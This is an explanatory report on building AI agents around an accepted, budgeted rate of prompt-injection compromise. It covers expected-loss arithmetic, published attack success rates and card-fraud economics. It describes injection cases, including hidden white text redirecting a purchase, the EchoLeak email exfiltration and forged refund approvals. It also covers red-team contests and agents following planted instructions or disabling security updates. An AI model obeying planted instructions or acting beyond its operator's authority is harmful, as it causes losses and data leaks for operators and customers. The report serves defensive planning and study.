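# Designing autonomous AI agents around an accepted rate of compromise

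## What does it mean to accept a rate of compromise?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a job by taking actions such as searching, reading, filling in forms, sending messages and sometimes spending money. The person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets what it may do is its operator. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text that manipulates it into doing something the operator never wanted. Developers have made this manipulation rarer but have not eliminated it. An operator can wait for a better defence, or can estimate how often manipulation will succeed, decide how much loss is acceptable, and set limits on the agent that keep losses near that amount. Banks and shops already take the second approach, and keep trading even though they expect some card fraud and theft.

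### Agents and prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. The model outputs a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model then outputs its next request. The loop runs until it meets a stopping condition, usually that the job is done.

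Suppose a small firm tells its agent to reorder ten boxes of printer paper. Someone has added a line under the price list on the supplier's web page, in white text on a white background, saying that purchasing assistants should choose the gift-wrapped boxes. A human visitor wouldn't see the line, but the agent's software passes all the page's text to the model along with the firm's request, and the agent orders the gift-wrapped boxes. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in content an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. This one costs the firm a few dollars, but if the hidden text gave a new bank account number instead, the firm could lose the whole payment.

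David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is so hard to stop. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely because a database engine can keep commands separate from values. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks one part as instructions and another as data. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, but the model still has no built-in way to separate them from other text, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

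The planted text does not have to be an instruction, either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false, but the email reads the same either way. The paper argues informally from such examples that any fixed rule strict enough to stop every attack of this kind must also block some honest requests. This argument holds only where the agent has no independent way to check the claim. If the firm keeps approvals in a system that outsiders cannot write to, the agent's software can look up the refund there. But a lot of everyday business relies on claims that nobody has recorded, and the argument still applies to those.

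The harm that manipulative text can do depends on what the agent can do after reading it. A manipulated agent can do more damage than a chatbot that only produces a bad answer, because the agent uses whatever access it has. OpenAI notes that for browser agents this can include much of what their users can do, from sending money to deleting files. *From LLM to agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025. One crafted email, which the victim did not have to open, could cause the assistant to collect internal files and chat logs and send them to an attacker's server.

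### Compromise, error and misuse

A compromise here means an event in which an agent takes an action that an attacker chose and the operator did not authorise. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe an ordinary error in which an agent whose goal is to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they force restarts. The same guidance describes misuse, in which an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs", which destroys evidence. Better handling of untrusted web pages would not prevent this, because the harmful request comes from the agent's own user.

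Designers usually draw this line by specifying which text the system trusts. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a security system for agents, treats the user's request and the agent's configuration as trusted, and web pages, files and tool output as untrusted material, where a compromise starts.

Compromise may well be the smaller part of what goes wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on office and household tasks in a simulated set of nine apps, then added one hazard at a time. With injected text, the models failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks they had previously solved. That figure rose to 21.8% when a write failed with an ambiguous error message, which is an ordinary fault. It was highest, at 42.2%, when someone else sent a message asking for a change to the task that only the user had the right to make.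 This last hazard is hard to classify as compromise, because the same request to redirect a payment could come from an honest friend or a fraudster, and an operator will often have to record the event before learning which it was.

Compromise should still be distinguished from error, because an attacker adapts. Someone who finds a text that works will use it again on every agent that reads it, whereas misreading one invoice does not make an agent more likely to misread the next. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to agents, estimates the likelihood of an attack by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the attack needs. For a failure such as a hallucination, it uses the chance that the event happens by itself. A limit on refunds reduces the loss in either case, so operators who use one to guard against attack also get some protection against error. But a sum set aside for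 compromise will not cover an agent's own mistakes, and an operator needs a separate estimate for those.

### Preventing compromises and limiting what they cost

One design aim is to stop every compromise. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* states this aim as a hope for agents that can take on high-value tasks without significant risk from injections. The company rewards its models in training for refusing planted instructions, scans incoming content with classifiers, and pays human experts to look for new attacks. It reported that about 1% of a persistent test attacker's attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, and called that rate a "meaningful risk". At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

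Some engineers want prevention that does not depend on the model's judgement. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how insurers might cover agents, single out a design named CaMeL, which separates the flow of commands from the flow of data. This separation provides a guarantee, whereas a detector's protection is only probabilistic. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that a system that cuts every link between outside content and the agent's actions will ignore the department head's real approval as well as the forged one.

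The other aim is to limit the damage from each compromise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains this with a customer service clerk who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the clerk and succeed, so the company trains the clerk and also has its payment software cap the refund any one customer can get. OpenAI has also compared prompt injection with online scams, which nobody has fully solved either, but The Decoder, a technology news site, called that comparison misleading. The objection has some merit, because a clerk who has been fooled once becomes warier, while an unchanged model may fall for the same text every day, in every copy. This is a reason to expect more compromises from an agent than from a clerk with the same job, but the cap works the same way whoever issues the refund.

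Most operators need both prevention and limits on damage. Prevention misses some attacks, and over enough tasks even a small share of misses leads to regular incidents. Limits alone are also inadequate, because an agent that follows most of the planted text it meets will exhaust any sensible allowance, and each incident takes staff time even when the money is recovered. Some harm is also unaffected by a spending limit. If an agent sends a customer's medical file to a stranger, a refund can't undo the disclosure, so the operator has to rely on stopping the attack or keeping the file out of the agent's reach.

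The six agencies are more cautious than either camp. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practice matures. David C similarly argues that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An operator who accepts a rate of compromise can agree with much of this. The disagreement is over whether well-made limits can turn a risky task into a low-risk one, or whether the operator should leave that task to people.

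### Expected loss and the four controls

Four quantities determine what an operator should expect to lose over a period:

**expected loss = tasks × exposure rate × attack success rate × loss per compromise**

The exposure rate is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack. The attack success rate is the share of those attacks that lead to a compromise. Their product is the compromise rate, the share of all tasks that end in a compromise.

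In a hypothetical example, the firm with the purchasing agent runs 100,000 tasks a year, and one in a thousand is attacked. If 2% of those 100 attacks succeed, the firm suffers two compromises a year. At $500 each, its expected annual loss is $1,000, or one cent per task. Halving any one of the four quantities (tasks, attack rate, success rate or loss per compromise) halves the expected annual loss, so a firm that cannot make its model harder to fool can save as much by halving the loss from each compromise.

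The formula closely resembles one that security analysts already use. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss, and vulnerability as the probability that an attack becomes a loss. The number of tasks times the exposure rate gives the frequency of attacks, and the attack success rate corresponds to vulnerability. Trout and colleagues propose a similar formula for pricing insurance, which multiplies severity, probability and usage. They expect severity to come from incident records and adversarial testing, probability from simulated deployments until claims data exist, and usage from counts of actual use.

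Measuring exposure separately from success matters because an agent that has never met an attack can look robust. Lia and Dipta measured both. With all four of their hazards present, the injected text reached the agent in 56.0% of runs, the agent followed it in 19.5% of the runs it reached, and the overall rate was 10.2%. The first two rates multiply to 10.9% instead because each figure is a separate average over 16 models. Lia and Dipta planted the text themselves, so the 56.0% does not measure how often a working agent meets an attack.

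If the firm bases its loss per compromise on its average order, but attackers target its largest orders, the estimate will be too low, possibly by a lot. It is safer to run the calculation for each type of task and add up the results.

An operator has four controls to work with, and they act on different parts of the product.

| Control | What the operator fixes | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
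| Loss budget | The amount it agrees in advance to lose over a period, and its response when that amount is gone | Number of tasks, since the usual response is to slow, narrow or stop the agent's work |
| Spending cap | The most the agent can pay or consume, enforced by software the agent cannot alter | Loss per compromise |
| Reversibility requirement | Which actions someone must be able to undo, and for how long | Loss per compromise, through the share the operator recovers |
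| Blast-radius limit | Everything a compromised agent could reach, change or disclose before someone stops it | Loss per compromise, and sometimes the exposure rate |

The attack success rate is missing from the last column. It depends mainly on prevention, so limits alone do not suffice. However, a tight enough limit can also work as prevention. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a price quote contains planted instructions to email it to an outside auditor. The attack fools the model, but the user had named the only permitted recipient, so the monitoring software blocks the message and no compromise occurs.

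Limits also have to apply to the combined effect of an agent's actions. Du and colleagues describe a planted log entry that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. Similarly, a cap of $200 per transfer still lets an agent move $10,000 if it can make fifty transfers.

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the compromised agent can access. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with far more access than it needs, covering the firm's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions. If the agent had access only to a product catalogue and a small prepaid account, the attacker could take very little.

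The formula gives an average, and a single year can differ considerably from it. If compromises occur independently, the firm that expects two a year has about a 14% chance of seeing none and a 5% chance of seeing five or more. If one planted text can compromise many agents at once, bad years become much worse.

### What the operator accepts

The Open Group says that once managers have a risk estimate, they can accept the risk, pay for protection that reduces it to an acceptable level, or buy cover from someone else. Du and colleagues trace the idea of including an acceptable level of risk in a computer's access rules to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. Few organisations adopted the idea while the users were human. Du and colleagues think agents are different because they act at machine speed and the threat of punishment doesn't deter them.

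Accepting a rate of compromise means planning and paying for it. The operator sets money aside for losses, assigns someone to track them, and makes sure everyone knows beforehand what happens when the money runs out. Accepting the rate does not mean approving of the harm. A shop that budgets for theft still calls the police, and an operator who expects two compromises a year should still investigate both, compensate the people harmed, and try to have fewer the next year.

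An operator cannot accept every loss, because some losses fall on other people. The Open Group measures risk for the party that bears the economic loss and classes others, such as consumers whose private data leak, as secondary stakeholders. The expected-loss formula likewise counts harm to a customer only to the extent that the operator pays for it. A firm's right to risk its own $1,000 does not extend to its customers' records, and an agent with a very low expected loss on the firm's books may still seriously harm people who never agreed to any rate of compromise.

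## How often are agents compromised, and can the rate be brought to zero?

The expected-loss formula requires an attack success rate, and developers now publish many of them. In tests from 2026, between zero and more than 30% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, the kind of work and the safeguards. The newest models do much better than those of a few months earlier. But no test has shown that the true rate is zero, and for some kinds of work there is a good argument that it can't be.

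### The newest measured rates

A system card is a developer's account of the tests it ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July, reports results from four prompt injection tests.

The first uses attacks from Gray Swan, an AI security company that pays members of the public to manipulate AI models. In 28 scenarios where an agent wrote code, operated a computer or called other tools, participants tried to plant text that would make the agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models and ran them on Opus 5. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

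The same attacks succeeded more often against other models. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, the previous version. The figure was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9% for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. An operator who switched from Luna to Opus 5 would cut this rate by a factor of about 22.

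The contestants wrote these attacks before Opus 5 came out, though, so the benchmark mainly measures how the model handles attacks that fooled other models. Someone who studies a particular target can do better. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), which Anthropic cites as a warning against relying on fixed sets of attacks, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its own rules). For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate was near zero. After tuning their attacks to each defence, the researchers got through most of them more than 90% of the time.

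Anthropic's other three tests therefore use attackers who refine their texts. The coding and computer use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The browsing test used attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, with 10 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic ran every test with and without safeguards. The safeguard for coding and computer use was a set of probes, which scan what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The safeguard for browsing was auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

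| Opus 5, reasoning before it acts | Successful attempts, bare model | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

These rates could overstate or understate how often a working agent would be compromised. Anthropic notes that its test attackers practise on the scenarios they will face and get many tries, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the operator has set up the agent and risks detection with each attempt. But Shade prepared its attacks for the coding test on earlier models, then used them on Opus 5. An attacker who prepared on Opus 5 itself might have broken more than 13 scenarios. Anyone can rent the same model and practise on it, so a real attacker can share some of the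 tester's advantages.

OpenAI's results show a similar improvement from a worse starting point. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.21% of OpenAI's own automated attacks, which hid malicious instructions in outside content, succeeded against Astra. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below 8.5%. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the same family of automated attackers it uses for this test, whereas Gray Swan's attacks come from outside the company.

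Both companies released newer models in November, but evidence so far is mixed on whether upgrading improves resistance to attack. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September models, notes better resistance to injection. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found its November models worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted what they refuse. A jailbreak is a different attack from an injection, but the regression is a reason to repeat injection tests with every new version.

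### One model, several rates

Anthropic's results for four of its own models, all without safeguards, show why operators can't look up a single attack success rate for a model.

| Model, reasoning before it acts | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browsing, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
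| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

When Anthropic first reported on Mythos 5, the model had the best result to date on a Gray Swan injection benchmark and also resisted attacks well in coding and computer use. In a browser, however, 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded, and red-teamers broke 71 of the 129 scenarios. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan attacks but about 32 times better in the browser. The Gray Swan score would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a browser agent to run without safeguards. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against either model.

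Letting Opus 4.8 reason at length before acting cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

OpenAI's models show the same instability. On Gray Swan's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most resistant of three versions, followed by Terra and then Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the reverse order in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, where attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI also gave Sol a browsing task where it could find a message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised that test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52%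 figure is not an estimate of everyday risk. The results suggest that a model can ignore most hidden instructions in one setting and follow them readily in another.

Two rates aren't necessarily comparable just because they come from benchmarks with the same name. Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0% within 15 Gray Swan attempts, and OpenAI's gives 27.0%. OpenAI used a later collection of 1,810 attacks from two rounds of contests, and may have tested a later version of the model. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from these different collections, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra.

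An attack success rate used for planning has to come with a description of the job, the tools, the safeguards and the attacks. Published rates are useful for ruling out weak models, but to get a number for its formula, an operator has to attack its own agent, configured as it will run.

### Averages and weak spots

A rate per attempt is an average, and the averages in these tests hide a pattern that matters for losses.

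In the coding test, if each of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 had an independent 0.56% chance of success, a scenario would have about a 33% chance (0.9944²⁰⁰) of surviving all 200 attempts, and about 27 of the 40 scenarios would break. Only 13 broke, so the roughly 45 successes in 8,000 attempts must have clustered in a minority of scenarios, while the rest withstood all 200 attempts.

Successes were most concentrated in computer use, where all of the roughly 15 against the bare model came from one of 14 scenarios. About one attempt in 13 succeeded in that scenario, and none of the 2,600 attempts in the others did, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any scenario. In browsing, about 48 successes fell within 11 scenarios, and more than four in ten attempts on those scenarios succeeded.

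The same clustering appeared in older models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and more than 99% within a hundred.

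An attacker who picks targets blindly therefore gains less from persistence than the simple formula predicts. But an attacker who can find out which kind of task is most vulnerable will attack only that kind, and will succeed at its local rate of one in 13 or four in ten. If the operator finds in its own tests that most successful attacks involve one type of task, it could prevent most compromises, with little loss of useful work, by taking that task away from the agent or putting a person in charge of it.

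The pattern also affects which published rate fits the formula. The rate for one attempt fits when each attacked task meets one planted text. If an attacker can send a hundred emails about the same invoice, the operator should count them as one attack and use the chance that at least one works. Multiplying the rate for one attempt by a hundred would overstate the danger, and using it unchanged would understate it.

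### What zero successes can establish

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called Opus 5's clean record in the browser a big deal, since OpenAI had said the problem might never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but it covers only 129 scenarios, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

Suppose an attacker with ten attempts can break a share *p* of all scenarios like these. The chance that 129 scenarios drawn at random all survive is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%, so finding no breaks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit. After *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/129, or 2.3%.

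The limit has to be based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent trials. The bare model's outcomes were strongly clustered by scenario. Treating every attempt as independent would wrongly lower the limit to 0.23%. Adding the clean records of Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't lower the limit either, since all the models faced the same scenarios.

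The hypothetical firm with the purchasing agent expects 100 attacked tasks a year and assumes that 2% of the attacks will succeed. A perfect score in this test is compatible with that rate. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 different scenarios in which no attack succeeded, and for 0.01% about 30,000. Even then, the limit would apply only to scenarios of the kind tested. Anthropic curated its 129 environments, and they are not a random sample of the websites that a given operator's agent will visit.

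In the browser test, auto mode lowered the rate of successful attacks far more than upgrading the model did. Without auto mode, upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced the rate from 31.5% to 3.70%, a factor of between eight and nine. Switching on auto mode for Opus 4.8 reduced it from 31.5% to 0.08% (one successful attempt in 1,290), a factor of nearly 400. It therefore matters whether the red-teamers designed their texts to get past auto mode. If they aimed only at the model, the history of published defences suggests that attackers who study auto mode will find a way past it. An attack has to get past both the probes and the action classifier, which is harder than getting past one, but a determined attacker can look for texts that get past both.

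Adding a layer doesn't always help much, either. Probes reduced the rate for Mythos 5 in coding only from 0.45% to 0.41%, whereas they cut it by two-thirds for Opus 5 in the same test. The number of broken scenarios for Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11, though that may well be due to chance. An operator therefore can't assume that probes will help every model equally.

New tests also tend to find successful attacks where older ones found none. PromptArmor, an AI security company, says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and attacks aimed at data theft or ransomware. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but if its claim is right, no known benchmark had recorded a successful attack on this model until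 one tested a different kind of work.

### From a test to a working agent

As in Lia and Dipta's experiment, the testers planted the attacks themselves, so an operator can't use these results to estimate how often its own agent will encounter one. Anthropic chose its browser environments so that the agent would always see the planted text. TechRepublic likewise notes that OpenAI's figures are not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

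That leaves a large gap, because exposure counts for as much in the formula as success does. At the bare Opus 5 success rate of 3.70%, an agent that does 100,000 browser tasks a year would suffer 3.7 compromises a year if one task in 1,000 met a single attack, but only one about every three years if one task in 10,000 did. An operator who knows the exposure rate only to within a factor of ten would therefore improve the estimate more by measuring exposure than by working out whether the success rate is 2% or 4%.

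An operator can estimate exposure from its own records by having people read a random sample of what the agent read and count the planted texts. The rule of three applies here too, so finding no attacks in 3,000 sampled tasks is still consistent with an exposure rate of up to 0.1%, or 100 attacks a year for this agent. Counting alarms from probes takes less work but is less reliable. In the Opus 5 coding test, probes stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, so a count of alarms misses some of the most dangerous texts, while false alarms inflate it.

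An agent's exposure to attacks can also jump. Anthropic warns that one text on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. An agent that reads only the firm's own files may go a year without encountering an attack, while one that reads product reviews may encounter the same malicious text hundreds of times in a week. Last year's average is a poor guide if what the agent reads changes.

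Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 contest participants who made 5.7 million attempts to attack 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts worked, but only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, ever succeeded. The figures mix jailbreaks with injections, so they don't give an injection rate, but they suggest that many would-be attackers fail completely while a skilled minority succeeds repeatedly. Success also varied by model. In the company's November 2026 contest, the share of attempts that worked ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Prizes attract skilled attackers, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize fund for attacks on agents. A thief's reward depends on what the agent can reach, so an agent with access to large payments is likely to attract better attackers than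 one that orders paper.

Anthropic's Project Vend shows what persistent manipulation of an agent looks like in practice. In 2025 the company let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with real stock and money. The customers were mostly staff, and they talked the agent into discount codes and free goods over the office chat. The agent also made expensive mistakes without their help, such as selling metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. The project is weak evidence about rates today, because the model was several generations older than Opus 5 and curious employees at an AI company test an agent far more than ordinary shoppers would. But the customers needed no deception to get discounts. They openly asked for them and gave a reason, and the agent had the authority to agree.

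### Must some attacks always succeed?

One argument that agents will always be open to manipulation is David C's point that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. This is a sound argument against a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of compromise. A system can lack any proof of safety and still fail only once in a million attacks. The rate fell from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 without any such boundary, and nobody knows how much further training can lower it.

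The other argument concerns false claims, like the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email, and it does set a minimum when the agent can judge requests only by their text. If honest and fraudulent requests read exactly alike, the agent will grant both at the same rate. For example, paying half of them at random lets half the frauds succeed and denies half the honest customers their refunds.

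In practice honest and fraudulent messages usually differ a little. Let *h* be the share of honest requests that the agent grants and *a* the share of fraudulent ones. Let *d* be the biggest difference that any test of the text could achieve between how often it flags fraudulent messages and how often it flags honest ones. Then

***a* ≥ *h* − *d***

If *d* is 0.90 and the operator wants to grant 98% of honest requests, at least 8% of fraudulent ones will succeed. A better model can get closer to that limit but can't go below it. Attackers can raise the limit by copying real messages more closely, which makes *d* smaller.

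An independent check, such as a protected record of approvals or a call to the customer on a known number, can bring this minimum almost to zero. But someone has to keep the record or make the call, and the check will delay some honest requests. For a $20 refund, it may cost more than the fraud. So the minimum often depends on how much the operator is willing to spend, and an operator may sensibly accept some compromises even where it could prevent almost all of them.

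The argument is also much weaker for planted instructions than for false claims. An honest seller has little reason to put text in a price list telling purchasing assistants which box to choose, so an agent that ignores such text loses almost no real business. Coding agents are an exception, because they are supposed to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation, and an attacker can add a step. But in many kinds of work, agents lose little by ignoring instructions from strangers, and there the rate of compromise could fall very far.

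The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI publish mostly measure resistance to planted instructions. The steep fall in attack success rates shows that models can learn to resist such text, but it is weak evidence about an agent that grants refunds to people with convincing stories. A fair test of that agent would mix true and false stories and report both *a* and *h*. Anthropic's browser table counts only attacks, so a reader can't tell how much legitimate work auto mode blocked while reducing the attack success rate to zero.

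An operator can get a rate of exactly zero for a particular action by making the action impossible. An agent with no means of paying can't be tricked into paying, and some designs restrict what injected text can trigger even when the agent can pay. For any action that remains possible, the operator needs to plan for a rate above zero. For planted instructions, a cautious choice is the upper limit from tests of its own agent. That limit would be 2.3% after 129 scenarios without a compromise, and the operator can lower it by testing more scenarios. For unverified claims, the operator can start from the fraud its human staff already let through on the same job. It should revise both figures as incidents come in, because attackers who learn what an operator tolerates may adapt to it.

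## How do card payments and shops decide how much loss to tolerate?

An operator that has to plan for some compromises must decide how much loss to tolerate, as card companies and shops did long ago. Card companies and shops could prevent almost all fraud and theft by checking every customer thoroughly, but the checks would cost more than the losses and drive honest customers away. The card industry measures its losses closely, and European law lets payment companies skip more checks when their fraud rates are lower. Shops know much less about what they lose and why, so they have struggled to tell whether self-checkout machines save more in wages than they cost in missing goods.

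### Why the best amount of fraud is above zero

In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, a 2022 essay on payments, Patrick McKenzie imagines a new director of fraud who has to give the chief executive a target for fraud losses. McKenzie thinks a target of zero would be as silly as a marketing director's plan to spend nothing on marketing. The fraud director could reach zero only by trusting nobody. For example, a shop could require a handshake before every sale. That would work well against foreign fraud gangs, who can't turn up in person, but it would also exclude honest customers who live too far away.

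The checks that online shops actually use have a milder form of the same drawback. When a shop asks for a billing address to verify the card, some buyers give up rather than fill in another box. Letting people buy without an account increases both sales and fraud, because the shop has no history for those buyers. Some shops therefore save their most annoying checks, such as a phone call or a texted code, for the orders that look riskiest.

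McKenzie took the idea, partly without realizing it, from Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*. In the podcast episode *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie quotes Davies's description of fraud as an "equilibrium quantity". Nobody can check everything or get by checking nothing, so the amount of checking an economy chooses determines how much fraud it gets.

The argument amounts to a rule about the next dollar. A business should keep spending on prevention as long as the next dollar saves more than a dollar, and the profit it loses when a check puts off honest buyers counts as part of the cost. If *x* is what the business spends on checks, *F*(*x*) the fraud losses that remain, and *S*(*x*) the profit lost on honest sales, the business wants to minimise

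**total cost = *x* + *F*(*x*) + *S*(*x*)**

It reaches the minimum when one more dollar of checks would reduce fraud by exactly one dollar plus the extra profit lost on honest sales. A hypothetical online shop might face these choices, where each row adds a check to the ones above it:

| Checks | Yearly cost of checks | Fraud losses | Profit lost on honest sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
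| Verify the billing address | $1,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $14,000 |
| Text a code to risky buyers | $3,000 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $12,500 |
| Phone every new customer | $6,000 | $1,000 | $14,500 | $21,500 |

The text messages are worth adding, because they prevent $5,000 of fraud and cost $3,500 in fees and lost profit. The phone calls would lose the shop money. They prevent $4,000 of fraud for $3,000 in spending on checks, but they also put off honest buyers who would have brought in $10,000 of profit. If the shop counted only its spending on checks, the calls would look worthwhile. The shop does best if it skips them and accepts $5,000 of fraud a year.

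That $5,000 of fraud is the best amount only with the checks now available, and a cheaper check would lower that amount. Similarly, an operator of AI agents should lower its accepted rate of compromise when a more resistant model or a better safeguard becomes available at a similar price.

The rule also explains why some businesses accept far more fraud than others. Suppose a customer places an order at price *P* for goods that cost the shop *c*. If the order turns out to be fraudulent, the shop loses the goods, and the bank takes back the payment and charges a fee *f*. Let *q* be the chance that the order is fraudulent. Accepting the order is profitable on average when

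**(1 − *q*)(*P* − *c*) > *q*(*c* + *f*), which simplifies to *q* < (*P* − *c*) / (*P* + *f*)**

If a fraudulent $80 order incurs a $15 fee, a software company that spends $8 to supply the product should accept the order unless the chance of fraud is above 76%. A shop selling game consoles that cost it $72 should refuse the order once the chance is above about 8%. McKenzie writes that sellers of software and streaming, whose margins are often above 90%, care much more about losing customers than about fraud, while sellers of expensive hardware may hold every first order until someone has spoken to the buyer.

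The 76% applies only to the most doubtful order that the software company should accept. Nearly all of its other orders are honest, so its overall fraud rate can still be very low. A business therefore can't tell from its average fraud rate whether its cutoff is right. It has to look at the riskiest orders it accepts and the safest ones it refuses.

McKenzie writes from knowledge of the industry and offers no data on what level of fraud is best. The argument shows that the best level is above zero wherever stopping the last few frauds would cost more than the shop loses to them, which is very likely true of most online shops. A particular shop can't use the argument to work out whether its current losses are too high, and a manager who has never measured them could use it to excuse almost any amount.

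### What card fraud costs

In the United States, most of the loss from a stolen card number ends up with the shop that accepted it. The cardholder can be charged up to $50, which banks almost always waive, and the bank bears the rest at first. The bank then recovers the money from the shop's payment processor, which recovers it from the shop. McKenzie notes that this happens mostly automatically and almost never involves a lawyer, since a lawsuit over an $80 order could take 18 months and cost $100,000.

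Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to press coverage collected on the Nilson Report's *News & Events* page. Newspapers were still quoting that total as the latest available in June 2026. People used cards for $51.920 trillion of purchases and cash withdrawals in 2024 (Nilson Report, *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide*, 2025), so fraud took 6.43 cents of every $100, or about 6.4 basis points (hundredths of one per cent). The Nilson Report projects losses of $41.06 billion by 2030, an increase of about 3.5% a year.

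The United States accounts for about a quarter of card spending but 42% of fraud losses. Those shares imply that fraud takes roughly 11 cents of every $100 spent there and 5 cents elsewhere. The size of the gap fits McKenzie's view that the amount of fraud depends on what businesses and governments choose to do about it, but the totals don't show which choices are responsible.

A low fraud rate can still add up to a lot of money. Payment fraud across the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Central Bank (ECB). Cards accounted for €1.3 billion and credit transfers, which go directly from one bank account to another, for €2.5 billion. Yet the fraud rate on transfers was only 0.001%, because people and companies move so much money that way.

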